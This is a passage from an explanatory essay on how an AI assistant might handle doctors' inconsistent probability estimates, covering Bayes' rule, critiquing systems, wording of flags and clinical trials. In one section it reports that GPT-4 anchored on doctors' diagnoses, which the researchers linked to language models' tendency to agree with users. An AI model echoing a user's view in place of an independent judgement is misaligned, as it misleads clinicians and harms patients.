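Defenders of deference also doubt that an outsider can judge a doctor's reasoning from the estimates alone. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket, but takes nothing when there is only one. His preferences look inconsistent to anyone who does not know that he never takes the last piece of fruit. *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (Luchins, 2012) questions the view that medical decisions come down to explicit rules and that following them will necessarily improve outcomes.

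Probability theory allows a doctor's estimates to depend on what the doctor knows. According to *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* (2014), a person's starting probability need not equal the base rate, because it reflects everything the person knows before the new evidence arrives. A later estimate can likewise reflect anything the doctor has learned since the earlier one.

Suppose, as before, that the doctor in the embolism case finds a swollen calf between the two estimates, which makes 85% correct. An assistant that has only the test result still calculates 52.9%. If the treatment threshold is 60% and the doctor accepts the assistant's figure, a patient with an 85% chance of a clot goes untreated. The assistant could have avoided this by saying nothing or by briefly asking the doctor what had changed.

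To check whether unrecorded information plausibly explains the doctor's estimate, the assistant can divide the odds of that estimate by the odds that Bayes' rule gives. The result is how strong the missing evidence would have to be. For 85%, it is a factor of about five, which one striking fact might supply. For 98%, it is about 44, which would make the missing evidence stronger than a positive mammogram is for breast cancer. The evidence must also be new. A doctor who had already noticed the swollen calf when choosing 20% cannot count it again to reach 85%.

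Some conflicts have no such explanation. The lung specialist who gives a 50% chance of cancer and a 70% chance that a biopsy will find it cannot be right about both, however much they know about the patient. The same is true of the 168 specialists who made conjunction errors in the survey by Arkes and colleagues, except any whose answers were equal only because of rounding.

Doctors at the bedside may also overlook much of what they could observe. *A Bayesian Network Analysis of the Diagnostic Process and its Accuracy* examines how clinicians estimated heart function in critically ill patients. The physicians' estimates had a sensitivity of 39% and a specificity of 74%, compared with 26% and 83% for students. For both groups, a positive judgement multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. The estimates depended directly on just two factors, one of them the use of noradrenaline, a drug that raises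 blood pressure. The researchers saw this as a sign of premature closure, or settling on an answer too early. An assistant could normally also find a patient's drug treatment in the record.

The assistant can include some bedside knowledge in its calculation if the doctor records it. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* demonstrates a method for suspected heart attacks that starts from a probability for the patient's age and sex, then applies published likelihood ratios to bedside findings. The case for deference is strongest for observations that nobody has written down or that the doctor could not easily put into words.

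### When the action stays the same

In the original embolism case, with no unrecorded information, the doctor's 85% and the coherent 52.9% are both above a treatment threshold of 40%, so interrupting the doctor would not change the decision. The conflict affects treatment only if the threshold lies between the two figures, for example at 60%.

Even when an error changes the treatment, it does little harm on average if the true probability is close to the threshold, and more harm the further away it is. At the threshold, the odds of disease equal the harm of treating a patient who does not have it, divided by the benefit of treating one who does. A threshold of 60% therefore means the harm is 1.5 times the benefit. Suppose a doctor treats 100 patients who each have a 52.9% chance of an embolism. About 53 of them gain one unit of benefit and 47 lose 1.5 units, for a net loss of about 18 units.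 If the true probability were 58%, the net loss would be 5 units.

Dangerous diseases with fairly safe treatments have low treatment thresholds, so an overestimate near the top of the scale often doesn't change the decision. Errors near the bottom can matter more. A doctor who still estimates a 20% chance of disease after a negative result, when the coherent figure is 3%, may order another scan that a 3% risk would not justify.

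An estimate can also affect later decisions. Suppose the treatment threshold is 40%. Both estimates are above it, so the doctor treats the patient. A second, independent test then comes back negative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15. An estimate of 85% falls to 46%, so treatment continues, while an estimate of 52.9% falls to 14%, so treatment stops. An assistant that checked only the immediate decision would find the conflict harmless and miss its effect on the later one.

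Decisions do not always follow from probability estimates. Berg and colleagues found no sign that the economists' inconsistency affected whether they had taken a PSA test, but men who reported that a doctor had influenced them were 27 percentage points more likely to have had the test, after adjusting for age, beliefs and other factors. This supports the view that incoherence often leaves decisions unchanged, but the evidence covers only patients' decisions. If patients rely on their doctors, errors in the doctors' own estimates matter more.

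Doctors may also knowingly act against their own judgement. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig describe a Virginia physician, Merenstein, who explained the benefits and harms of PSA screening to a patient. The patient declined the test and later died of prostate cancer, and a court found Merenstein's residency programme liable for a million dollars. He then began recommending the test to all his male patients, although he did not think the evidence supported it. He would have learned nothing from a warning that his actions did not fit his beliefs.

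### When silence would be indefensible

Doctors have limited attention, so a warning about a harmless conflict between estimates may make a doctor less likely to read the next warning. This is a reason for the assistant to stay silent by default, but it does not apply when a doctor asks whether a set of estimates is consistent. The doctor has then chosen to attend to the question, and an assistant that kept quiet about a conflict would mislead them.

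Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig accept that coherence matters when it serves a practical goal. They cite an experiment in which legal professionals and law students judged rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. Among the professionals, 45% found the defendant guilty when the evidence was presented as conditional probabilities, but only 32% did when the same evidence was presented as counts of people. Equal treatment under the law requires courts to present such evidence consistently. Patients have a similar interest in treatment that doesn't depend on how a laboratory words its report.

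Silence is also hard to defend when a doctor is about to act on a misread test. Parisien and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. A positive CT scan, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%, raises that chance to only about 15%. Among 100 such patients, about 28 would have a positive scan, and only about four of those would have a fracture. If a surgeon accepts these figures but treats the scan as near proof and plans to operate, the assistant has good reason to speak up before the operation.

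The birth case is even harder for someone who thinks the assistant should stay silent. Suppose an obstetrician gives the baby a 60% chance of turning and a 70% chance of a successful vaginal delivery once it has turned, but gives the whole sequence 65%. The doctor's own figures for the steps imply 42%. If the doctor would wait for a vaginal delivery only when its chance of success was above 50%, they would wait at 65% but perform a caesarean now at 42%. Unrecorded information cannot reconcile the three numbers, and the harm from waiting may be permanent. Hal Arkes, the first author of *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, also led the 2022 survey that included this kind of case. He and his colleagues concluded that the conjunction fallacy is likely a source of diagnostic and prognostic error.

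## The case for flagging the incoherence

The assistant should at least point out the conflict when silence could harm the patient. If the doctor in the embolism case accepts that the test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a flag adds only arithmetic to the doctor's own estimates. The assistant does not need to know how common embolism is or whether this patient has one, so it could flag the conflict correctly even if it were poor at diagnosis.

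The doctor then decides which number to change, if any. A doctor who found a swollen calf after giving the first estimate can explain the jump and continue. The lung specialist can decide whether the 50% for cancer is too low or the 70% for the biopsy is too high. An assistant that corrected the estimates would have to make that choice without having examined the patient.

This argument is weaker if the doctor has never said how accurate the test is. The assistant must then either ask, which takes time, or use published figures. Those figures may come from patients unlike this one, and the doctor can reasonably dispute them. Some checks work however accurate the test is. For example, the assistant can check that the pretest estimate lies between the estimates for a positive and a negative result.

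Leaving the choice to the doctor also has a cost, because the doctor may revise the wrong number. Any one of these changes would make the embolism estimates coherent:

| Figure the doctor changes | Old value | New value | Final chance of embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-test probability | 85% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Pretest probability | 20% | 56% | 85% |
| Specificity of the test | 80% | 96% | 85% |

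With a treatment threshold of 60%, only the first change affects treatment. A doctor who already wants to treat can remove the conflict by raising the pretest estimate. If the original 20% was right, the doctor's estimates are now coherent but the plan is still mistaken, and the doctor is perhaps more confident in it. The assistant can make this less likely by recording the pretest estimate and how accurate the doctor thinks the test is before the result arrives. The doctor may still revise them later, but needs a reason other than the result, which is not evidence of how likely the disease was before the test.

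### Finding a conflict

The assistant first has to collect the estimates. The safest source is a percentage the doctor typed in reply to a question. If the assistant reads notes instead, it should store each number with its exact wording, author and time. If a note contains only "embolism likely", the assistant should ask for a number or leave the phrase out of the check.

The assistant then has to establish that the estimates are comparable. They must concern the same event over the same period, and the assistant must know what information the doctor had when making each one. It is easy to miss that an estimate is conditional. Suppose an obstetrician gives the baby a 60% chance of turning and "vaginal delivery" a 70% chance. The second figure is coherent if it means the chance of vaginal delivery once the baby has turned, but if it means the chance that the baby turns and is then delivered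 vaginally, the doctor has made a conjunction error.

A single rule is often enough to show that two or three estimates are incoherent. The conjunction rule sets an upper limit on the chance that two events both happen, and a less familiar rule sets a lower limit. If two steps have an 80% and a 90% chance of success, the first fails in 20% of cases and the second in 10%, so both succeed in at least 70%. A doctor who estimates a 60% chance that both succeed is therefore incoherent, even though 60% is lower than the chance of either step succeeding.

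A more general method works for any number of estimates. The assistant lists every combination of events and looks for a way to divide 100 imaginary patients among them that matches all the doctor's figures. The embolism case has four combinations. Given the pretest estimate and the test's accuracy, 18 patients have an embolism and a positive result, 2 have an embolism and a negative result, 16 have a positive result but no embolism, and 64 have neither. Only 18 of the 34 patients with positive results, about 53%, have an embolism, so no division can also match the doctor's figure of 85%. With more events, a computer can do the search by linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions.

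The assistant can allow for rounding in the same search by replacing each estimate with a range. If the pretest estimate, the sensitivity and the specificity could each be off by 2.5 percentage points, the post-test probability could reach 60.5%, which is still far below 85%.

Even then, the assistant should ask questions before saying that the doctor's estimates are incoherent. If the estimate jumped after a test result, it should ask whether anything else changed the doctor's mind. If the doctor mentions a new finding, the assistant can include it in the calculation or drop the matter. If nothing else changed, it can state the conflict as a fact. If no new finding could explain the conflict, as with the lung specialist, the assistant should ask whether it has understood the estimates correctly.

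False flags mostly come from the early steps, since the arithmetic is easy. Unrecorded findings and overlapping diagnoses can cause them, and so can the way medical records are written. If a junior doctor wrote 20% and a consultant wrote 85%, the two disagree, but neither is incoherent. If someone pasted yesterday's note into today's, an estimate the doctor has since abandoned will look current.

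A small error rate can produce many false flags if real conflicts are rare. Suppose an assistant catches every real conflict but misreads 10% of the coherent pairs of estimates as conflicting. If 20 of every 100 pairs really conflict, it raises 28 flags, 8 of them false. If only 5 conflict, it raises 14 or 15 flags, about two-thirds of them false. The same base-rate effect makes a positive test for a rare disease unreliable. An assistant that reads notes therefore has more reason to begin with a question than one that asks doctors for percentages.

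### Critiquing systems

Software that critiques a doctor's plan instead of producing one has existed for more than forty years. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, described ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's plan for anaesthetising a patient, setting out its risks and the trade-offs between them. Trainee anaesthetists used it experimentally. Miller argued that critiquing had social, medical and medicolegal advantages over programs that imitate a physician's decisions and so, in effect, tell doctors how to practise. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a later project to build similar critiquing programs for mechanical ventilation and high blood pressure.

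These programs became known as critiquing systems. Hagglund's *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (1993) distinguishes two kinds. A "differential" critic compares the user's proposal with a standard solution, while an "analytical" critic evaluates the proposal itself. The ASTI 3 module, which checks prescriptions against five clinical guidelines on cardiovascular risk, is close to the differential kind. According to *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, it also generates text explaining why a doctor should not prescribe a treatment that the guidelines do not recommend. A coherence check is analytical because it does not need a standard solution.

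Hagglund points out that a critiquing program can be useful with only partial knowledge of its field. It can also be used where experts disagree, because it does not have to recommend one solution. But critiquing programs are usually harder to build than programs that give advice, because they must respond sensibly to a wide variety of proposals. This is less of a problem when checking coherence, because the rules of probability are the same whether the estimates concern a nodule or a birth. Most of the difficulty is in reading the estimates correctly.

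Doctors disagree about which critiques are worth having. HyperCritic, another early system, read general practitioners' electronic records and commented, unasked, on how they treated high blood pressure. In *Response of General Practitioners to Computer-Generated Critiques of Hypertension Therapy*, van der Lei, van der Does and colleagues (1993) had the program and eight human reviewers audit 20 charts covering 243 visits, then asked 14 general practitioners to judge the comments. The practitioners rated 65% of the program's comments as relevant or somewhat relevant and 16% as erroneous or possibly erroneous, almost the same as for the human reviewers. But the share that individual doctors considered relevant ranged from 0 to 82%. The study measured opinions of the comments, not whether anyone changed a treatment because of them.

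The timing of a flag may matter as much as its content. *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) reports experiments in which 145 people solved problems that seemed to need only common sense but required formal probability. Six teams of graduate students built critics for these problems and compared people who used them with control groups. Prompts before or during the task worked significantly better than corrections afterwards. Corrections alone were "almost always unsuitable", although they became more useful as the problems became harder. Each team had its own theory of the errors and its own design, so the comparison of timings is rough.

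The result complicates the case for flagging, because the assistant cannot detect a conflict until the doctor has given both estimates. It can still flag the conflict before the doctor acts. It could also help earlier, for example by showing the doctor, when they order the test, what a positive result would mean. Earlier help has to explain how the figures combine, because Arkes and colleagues found in their survey of obstetricians that just asking for the separate steps first made little difference.

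### Comparing the doctor's answers with the AI's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a language model in a role similar to a critiquing system's. The model was GPT-4 with special instructions. Seventy doctors in the United States, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI also wrote a synthesis showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctors could discuss the case with the AI before submitting their final answers.

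Physicians who did not know where the answers came from graded them out of 19 points on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The comparison figure of 75% is the second group's average before they consulted the AI. The gap between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, because the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

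The paper gives three figures for the AI alone, based on 30 of its answers: an average of 87% in the results section, a median of 89.5% in the discussion, and 90% in the abstract, which appears to be the median rounded up. The doctors' scores are averages, so 87% is the figure to compare them with. Assisted doctors did not score significantly differently from the AI alone.

The trial came closest to measuring clinical decisions in its scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, which together carried four points per case. In the group that answered first, these scores rose in 52 cases after the doctors consulted the AI and fell in 12. The paper reports no change in another 83, but these counts add up to 147, one more than the 146 cases it analysed. The gains totalled 102 points and the losses 13. Of the 43 doctors in this group, 14 never discussed a case with the AI beyond the required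 input, yet all 14 changed some answers after seeing its output.

These results suggest that doctors will reconsider an answer they have already given and usually improve it. But the results do not show that a coherence flag would have the same effect. The AI displayed its own diagnoses, and the doctors may have improved their answers by adopting some of them. Nobody gave probabilities, the cases were written summaries, and the volunteers were probably more favourable to AI than most doctors. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

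On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw them second. One possible reason is that reading the doctor's answers made the AI less independent. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case before considering those answers. To check whether it did, they compared doctors' initial answers with the AI's supposedly independent analyses in a sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

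The researchers call this anchoring and connect it with language models' tendency to agree with their users. They looked for it only after noticing it in the transcripts, and the sample is small, but the difference is very large. An AI that has read a doctor's diagnosis is therefore a poor source of independent support for it. An assistant meant to offer a second opinion should form it in a separate session, without access to the doctor's view.

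A coherence check has an advantage here because ordinary software can do the arithmetic and will get the same answer whatever the doctor believes. A language model must still read the notes and match the estimates, and it can make mistakes. In the trial, the AI reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual cut-off of 100.4°F, and withdrew the statement when the doctor objected. It also left out the synthesis in 10% of the cases where it went second. A coherence checker with these faults would raise some false flags and miss some real conflicts.

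### How to word a flag

A doctor may accept that two estimates conflict and still not know how to resolve the conflict. On the confidence-weighted score that Hefter and colleagues used, wrong answers outweighed right ones for 21 of the 30 physicians, including all 11 residents. The physicians' average was only slightly below zero, and the result does not show that most of the wrong answers were confident. But a doctor who is sure that a positive result nearly confirms the diagnosis may well conclude that the software made the mistake.

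The wording can make this problem better or worse. These are three ways to flag the embolism estimates:

| Wording | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare warning | "Your estimates of 20% before the test and 85% after it are inconsistent." |
| Question | "You put embolism at 20% before the test and 85% after it. Did anything besides the result change your mind?" |
| Natural frequencies | "Of 100 such patients, 20 have an embolism, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 80 without one, 16 also test positive. Does 85% still seem right?" |

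A bare warning is the quickest to read, but it gives the doctor no help and will be wrong whenever a new finding explains the jump. Asking whether there is such a finding avoids that mistake and can bring out information missing from the record. However, a doctor who has misread the test will answer "no" without learning of the error.

The third wording uses natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that preserve the base rate. The doctor can see that there are almost as many false positives as true ones. The 85% would be right only if about 56 of the 100 patients had an embolism, or if only about 3 of the 80 without one tested positive. A doctor who finds both implausible has a good reason to lower the 85%. The drawback is that this wording is almost a correction. It also depends on the 20% still being right, so the assistant should first ask whether anything has changed.

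The same form also works for outcomes that need two steps. For the obstetrician who put the whole sequence at 65%, the assistant could write, "Of 100 such births, the baby turns in 60, and 42 of those 60 end in a vaginal delivery." This shows that the births with both steps are a subset of the births with the first.

In experiments, doctors reason better with natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* recounts a study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely bowel cancer was after a positive test for blood in the stool. The correct answer was about 5%, but their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians received the same information as natural frequencies, and 16 of them answered correctly. A systematic review, *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*,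 cites five studies, three of them randomised trials, in which natural frequencies made estimates more accurate.

Many people still get the answer wrong when they are given natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which natural frequencies raised the success rate from about 4% to about 24%. The participants included lay people, and they had to work out the answer themselves. An assistant can do most of that work for the doctor, so these figures may understate how much the wording would help. On the other hand, the experiments supplied every number, whereas a doctor who sees a flag has to doubt one of their own estimates.

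Training can teach people to arrange the numbers for themselves. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, but 87% could after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) directly tested how a similar lesson affects coherence. He gave 43 trainee intelligence analysts in Canada eight problems about a person who belonged to one of two groups, and asked for the probability that the person belonged to each group. The analysts then learned to draw the information as a tree of counts and to check that the two probabilities added up to 100%.

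Before the lesson, 54% of the analysts gave probabilities that added up correctly in all eight problems, leaving aside three who mostly answered 50% for both groups. Afterwards 83% did. The share who always chose the group they had rated more probable also rose, from 53% to 83%. There was no control group, and the second test came straight after the lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain. But in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* (Pighin, Ghin and Tentori, 2026), lay people who only practised on repeated problems in natural frequencies did about as well as those who had brief training. Doctors who often see flags in this form might gradually learn to avoid the error, although that experiment did not test doctors resolving conflicts at work.

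Natural frequencies are less helpful when a patient has several tests. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problems expressed either as natural frequencies or as odds and likelihood ratios. For one positive test, 36.2% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. For two positive tests in a row, only 4.9% answered correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 10.6% with odds. With natural frequencies, the students had to turn the counts back into rates before applying the second test, whereas with odds they only had to multiply again.

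An assistant can do this step for the doctor. If the embolism patient has a second positive result, from an independent test of the same accuracy, the assistant can continue the count in its flag. Of the 34 patients who tested positive the first time, about 19 test positive again, and about 16 of those have an embolism. The chance of an embolism is now about 84%, so an estimate of 85%, which was far too high after one test, would be nearly right after two.

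## The case for correcting the estimate

A flag that counts out the patients with a clot already comes close to correcting the estimate. The argument for going further begins with doctors who cannot resolve a conflict in their estimates even after someone points it out. The residents in Athens stood by their answers after a long discussion of the conjunction rule, and the obstetricians surveyed by Arkes and colleagues did little better when they estimated each step first. Computers multiply probabilities correctly every time. If the treatment threshold is 60%, a doctor who acts on an estimate of 85% when the true figure is 52.9% gives a treatment that does more harm than good on average. If the assistant can work out the better number, withholding it protects the doctor's independence but leaves the patient worse off.

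This argument assumes that the assistant's number is better than the doctor's. How safe that assumption is depends on where the number comes from.

### Three kinds of correction

The assistant can take the doctor's pretest estimate and the test's accuracy as given, apply Bayes' rule and report 52.9%. The calculation relies on no medical opinion beyond what the doctor has already supplied or accepted.

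The assistant can also coherentize the doctor's estimates, which means replacing them with the nearest coherent set. This may change all of the estimates, because it holds none of them fixed.

Finally, the assistant can substitute its own estimate, taken from a risk score, a statistical model or a language model's reading of the record. This estimate can be right when all the doctor's numbers are wrong, and it can be useful even when the doctor's numbers are coherent. Its value depends entirely on how good the assistant's probabilities are.

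The urine culture question in the survey by Morgan and colleagues shows that a calculated probability can be a poor replacement for a doctor's estimate. The median answers were a 20% chance of infection before the culture and 80% after a positive result. For a practitioner who gave both answers, a calculation using the published likelihood ratio of 9 lowers the 80% to 69%. That is still more than eight times the highest figure the evidence supported, because the pretest estimate was far too high. The practitioner may also trust the new figure more because a computer produced it.

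### Choosing which number to change

The doctor can make the embolism estimates coherent by changing the post-test probability, the pretest probability or the assumed strength of the test. The rules of probability do not determine which one to change. An assistant that recalculates the post-test probability from the other two assumes that the doctor combined them incorrectly, rather than that either was wrong.

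Some evidence supports that assumption. After a positive result, the physicians in Rottman's study more often than not gave a higher probability than their own figures implied, and people often seem to average the chances of two steps when they should multiply them. The assumption is weaker for a doctor who typed 20% out of habit.

Coherentization spreads the change across the estimates, so no one has to decide which one is wrong. The usual method, least squares, picks the coherent set of estimates with the smallest sum of squared changes. For the lung specialist who gave 50% for cancer and 70% for a biopsy that finds it, the nearest coherent pair is 60% and 60%. Each estimate moves by 10 points, so the squared changes add up to 200. Moving only one estimate by 20 points would give 400. On a graph with one estimate on each axis, the method moves the doctor's point to the nearest point in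 the coherent region, which mathematicians call a projection.

The same method works for diagnoses that exclude one another and cover every possibility. The four estimates that came to 130% must fall by a total of 30 points. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when every estimate falls by the same amount, so each falls by 7.5 points. The obvious alternative is to divide every estimate by 1.3, which keeps them in proportion.

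| Diagnosis | Doctor's estimate | Least squares | Proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | 42.5% | 38.5% |
| Embolism | 40% | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| Heart failure | 30% | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| Something else | 10% | 2.5% | 7.7% |

Least squares makes sense if the doctor is as likely to be off by 7.5 points on a small estimate as on a large one. Proportional scaling makes sense if errors grow with the size of the estimate and the doctor has judged the ratios between diagnoses well. The doctor thought pneumonia was five times as likely as "something else", and scaling preserves that ratio, while least squares makes pneumonia 17 times as likely.

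Both methods lower the estimate for "something else", which is probably the wrong direction, because Redelmeier and colleagues found that doctors underestimate possibilities that nobody has named. Given that finding, a designer might leave "something else" at 10% and take 10 points from each named diagnosis. The resulting estimates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% are also coherent.

Least squares can also rule out a diagnosis. Suppose the doctor had given "something else" 5%. Subtracting an equal share of the excess from each estimate would make that one negative, so the method sets it to 0% and takes about 6.7 points from each of the others. Under Bayes' rule, no later test can raise a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

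Events that experts rate at zero sometimes occur. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013), in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, describe how three children's heart specialists estimated how often newborns with each of 27 heart diseases would have particular signs. Where the estimates did not add up to 100%, the researchers scaled them in proportion, so that 92.5% and 4.5% became 95.4% and 4.6%. They then compared the results with records of 200 babies. Most of the estimates were very reliable. For example, 44% of the 297 events rated between 41% and 50% occurred. But 74 of the 3,210 events rated at zero also occurred. Some of these mismatches may have arisen because the specialists had in mind what they would find in their own hospital, while the records held what other doctors reported by telephone. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggested reading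 every zero as a range of 0 to 4%.

### When repairs lead to different treatments

Coherentization gives stranger results when the estimates have to obey Bayes' rule. The doctor's estimates are 20% before the test and 85% after it. If the assistant treats the test's accuracy as fixed, the nearest coherent pair is about 34% and 70%. If it may also change the test's accuracy, the nearest coherent set has a pretest probability of 25%, a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 92% and a post-test probability of 79%. Most of the change falls on the specificity, which was 80%, even though that is the figure published research can best settle. This happens because a small change in specificity has a large effect on the post-test probability.

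If the 20% pretest estimate and the test's published accuracy are both correct, the probability after the test is below the 60% treatment threshold, and the patient should not be treated. The doctor would still treat at either 79% or 70%. Changing the original pair of estimates to 34% and 70% cuts the total squared error by about half, but the doctor still makes the wrong decision, and the pretest estimate, which was correct, is now wrong.

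In the birth case, two ways of making the estimates coherent lead to opposite decisions. Multiplying the obstetrician's estimates for the two steps, 60% and 70%, lowers the estimate for the whole sequence from 65% to 42%, which favours a caesarean. Least squares instead raises the step estimates to about 69% and 78% and lowers the sequence estimate only to 54%, which is above the 50% cut-off and favours waiting. Multiplying is easier to defend, because doctors are known to overestimate sequences of this kind and nothing suggests that the obstetrician underestimated the steps.

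A designer can build such knowledge into least squares by penalizing changes to trusted figures more heavily. If the penalty is large enough, those figures stay fixed and coherentization becomes a matter of calculating the others from them. But the penalties have to be based on evidence about medicine and about doctors' typical mistakes, which can't be derived from the rules of probability.

### Does coherentization improve accuracy?

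Predd and colleagues proved that better-scoring coherent sets must exist, and under the squared penalty the least-squares set is one of them. For the patient with four possible diagnoses, the penalty falls from 0.51 to 0.4875 if the patient has pneumonia, and by the same 0.0225 if any of the other diagnoses is correct.

The guarantee applies to the total penalty, not to each estimate. If the patient has pneumonia, the correction moves the pneumonia estimate further from the truth, from 50% to 42.5%, and the total penalty falls only because the other three estimates also fall. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics may care about only one of the four estimates. Proportional scaling lacks this guarantee under the squared penalty, which rises from 0.51 to about 0.53 if the patient has pneumonia. It does have a guarantee under a different proper penalty, based on logarithms.

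Collins and colleagues state the guarantee for rules that involve only addition and subtraction, such as the rule that exclusive diagnoses must total 100%. Bayes' rule involves multiplication and division, and they believed they were the first to apply coherentization to estimates related in that way. Coherentization therefore has the shortest track record on the estimates that matter most for interpreting test results.

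In experiments, making probability estimates coherent usually makes them more accurate. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) reports that it "invariably" did so, both for forecasts and for events whose probabilities the researchers knew.

In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the tribes' sizes and twelve facts about him. Each analyst's four estimates should have totalled 100%, but the average total was 154% in one group and 177% in another that used a standard analytic technique. Correcting each analyst's estimates by least squares reduced the average error, measured against the answers from Bayes' rule, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected sets reduced it to 9.

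The researchers also applied the repair to random numbers, and the average error fell from 33 points to 21, or by about 36%. This was almost exactly the proportion by which the repair reduced the analysts' error, even though the random numbers contained no information. The repair corrected the general level of the estimates but did not help identify the likeliest tribe. The same would be true of a doctor's list of diagnoses, because subtracting an equal amount from every estimate leaves the leading diagnosis in the lead, even if it is wrong.

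Larger gains come from combining several people's estimates and giving more weight to the more coherent people. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) reports improvements of up to 30% over simple averages from adjusting each person's estimates and then weighting them. Collins and colleagues reanalysed 58 students' answers to general knowledge questions and 2,858 people's answers to a problem based on Bayes' rule. Weighting reduced the error by up to 21.4% in the first set and 38.0% in the second. These gains are in addition to those from coherentization, because the simple averages also used repaired estimates. However, they are the best results from many combinations of group size and formula.

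The method can favor people whose estimates are perfectly coherent but badly wrong. Four people in the larger group answered 50% to every question, and the most severe weighting formulas sometimes gave them most of the influence. An assistant that helps one doctor with one patient also has no other people's estimates to weight. It could use the method only if several doctors had each estimated the same risks, as members of a hospital team might before a joint meeting.

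None of these experiments tested doctors. The researchers also knew which statements were logically connected, whereas an assistant has to work that out from a conversation or notes.

### Trials of computed probabilities

*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports a trial in ten emergency departments that tested something closer to replacing the doctor's estimate. A computer calculated the probability that a patient's heart muscle was short of blood, and doctors used it alongside the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Among patients without the condition, admissions to coronary care units fell from 15% to 12%, and the share sent home rose from 49% to 52%.

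In *Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients*, Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues (2009) asked clinicians to estimate the risk of an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) before the computer's estimate could influence them. The medical news outlet MDedge reported that 19.4% of patients in the control group had a high-radiation chest scan that found nothing, compared with 8.6% in the group with computed probabilities.

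*Multicenter, randomized trial of quantitative pretest probability* (2014) reports a later trial in four centres that also covered pulmonary embolism. It enrolled 550 adults with chest pain and breathlessness but no obvious diagnosis. Clinicians in one group received computed pretest probabilities for both conditions, with suggestions for reducing radiation and cost. Those in the control group received nothing.

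| Result | Control | Computed probabilities and advice |
|---|---|---|
| High chest radiation and no serious heart or lung diagnosis within 90 days | 33% | 25% |
| Median radiation to the chest | 0.34 mSv | 0.06 mSv |
| Median cost of care | $1,275 | $934 |
| Adverse events | 16% | 11% |

The difference in adverse events could be due to chance, but there was no sign that fewer scans put patients at risk. Roughly one patient in twelve avoided a large dose of radiation from a scan that would have found nothing serious. A plausible reason for the reduction in scans is that the computed probabilities were lower than the clinicians' own estimates, since practitioners in the survey by Morgan and colleagues overestimated the pretest probability in every scenario. However, the clinicians in the trial received advice along with the numbers, so the reduction can't be attributed to the numbers alone.

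None of these three trials checked whether a doctor's estimates fitted together. A French trial came closest to testing calculation. Roy and colleagues (2009), in *A computerized handheld decision-support system to improve pulmonary embolism diagnosis*, randomly assigned 20 emergency departments to a handheld computer program or to posters and pocket cards with the same kind of guidance. Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2018) describes how the program worked. The doctor entered the facts needed for a standard risk score, and then a pretest probability, which could be the score's figure or the doctor's own. The program marked each available test as appropriate or inappropriate. After each result, it updated the probability and recommended that the doctor consider embolism ruled out, consider it confirmed or keep testing.

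Roy and colleagues counted a set of tests as appropriate if it brought the probability of embolism below 5% or above 85%. The share of patients tested appropriately rose in both groups, but by 19.3 percentage points more in the departments with the program. The systematic review *Use of handheld computers in clinical practice* reports final shares of 55% with the program and 26% without it. Appropriately tested patients in the program's group also had fewer tests, 1.76 on average compared with 2.25.

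The measure of success favoured the program in two ways. It used Bayes' rule to grade decisions that the program had guided with the same rule. It also depended on a pretest estimate, which doctors recorded for 83.3% of patients in the program's group but only 37% in the other. Where the estimate was missing, Washington University in St. Louis notes, the researchers assumed the worst case, setting the pretest probability at 85% if the doctor had ruled embolism out.

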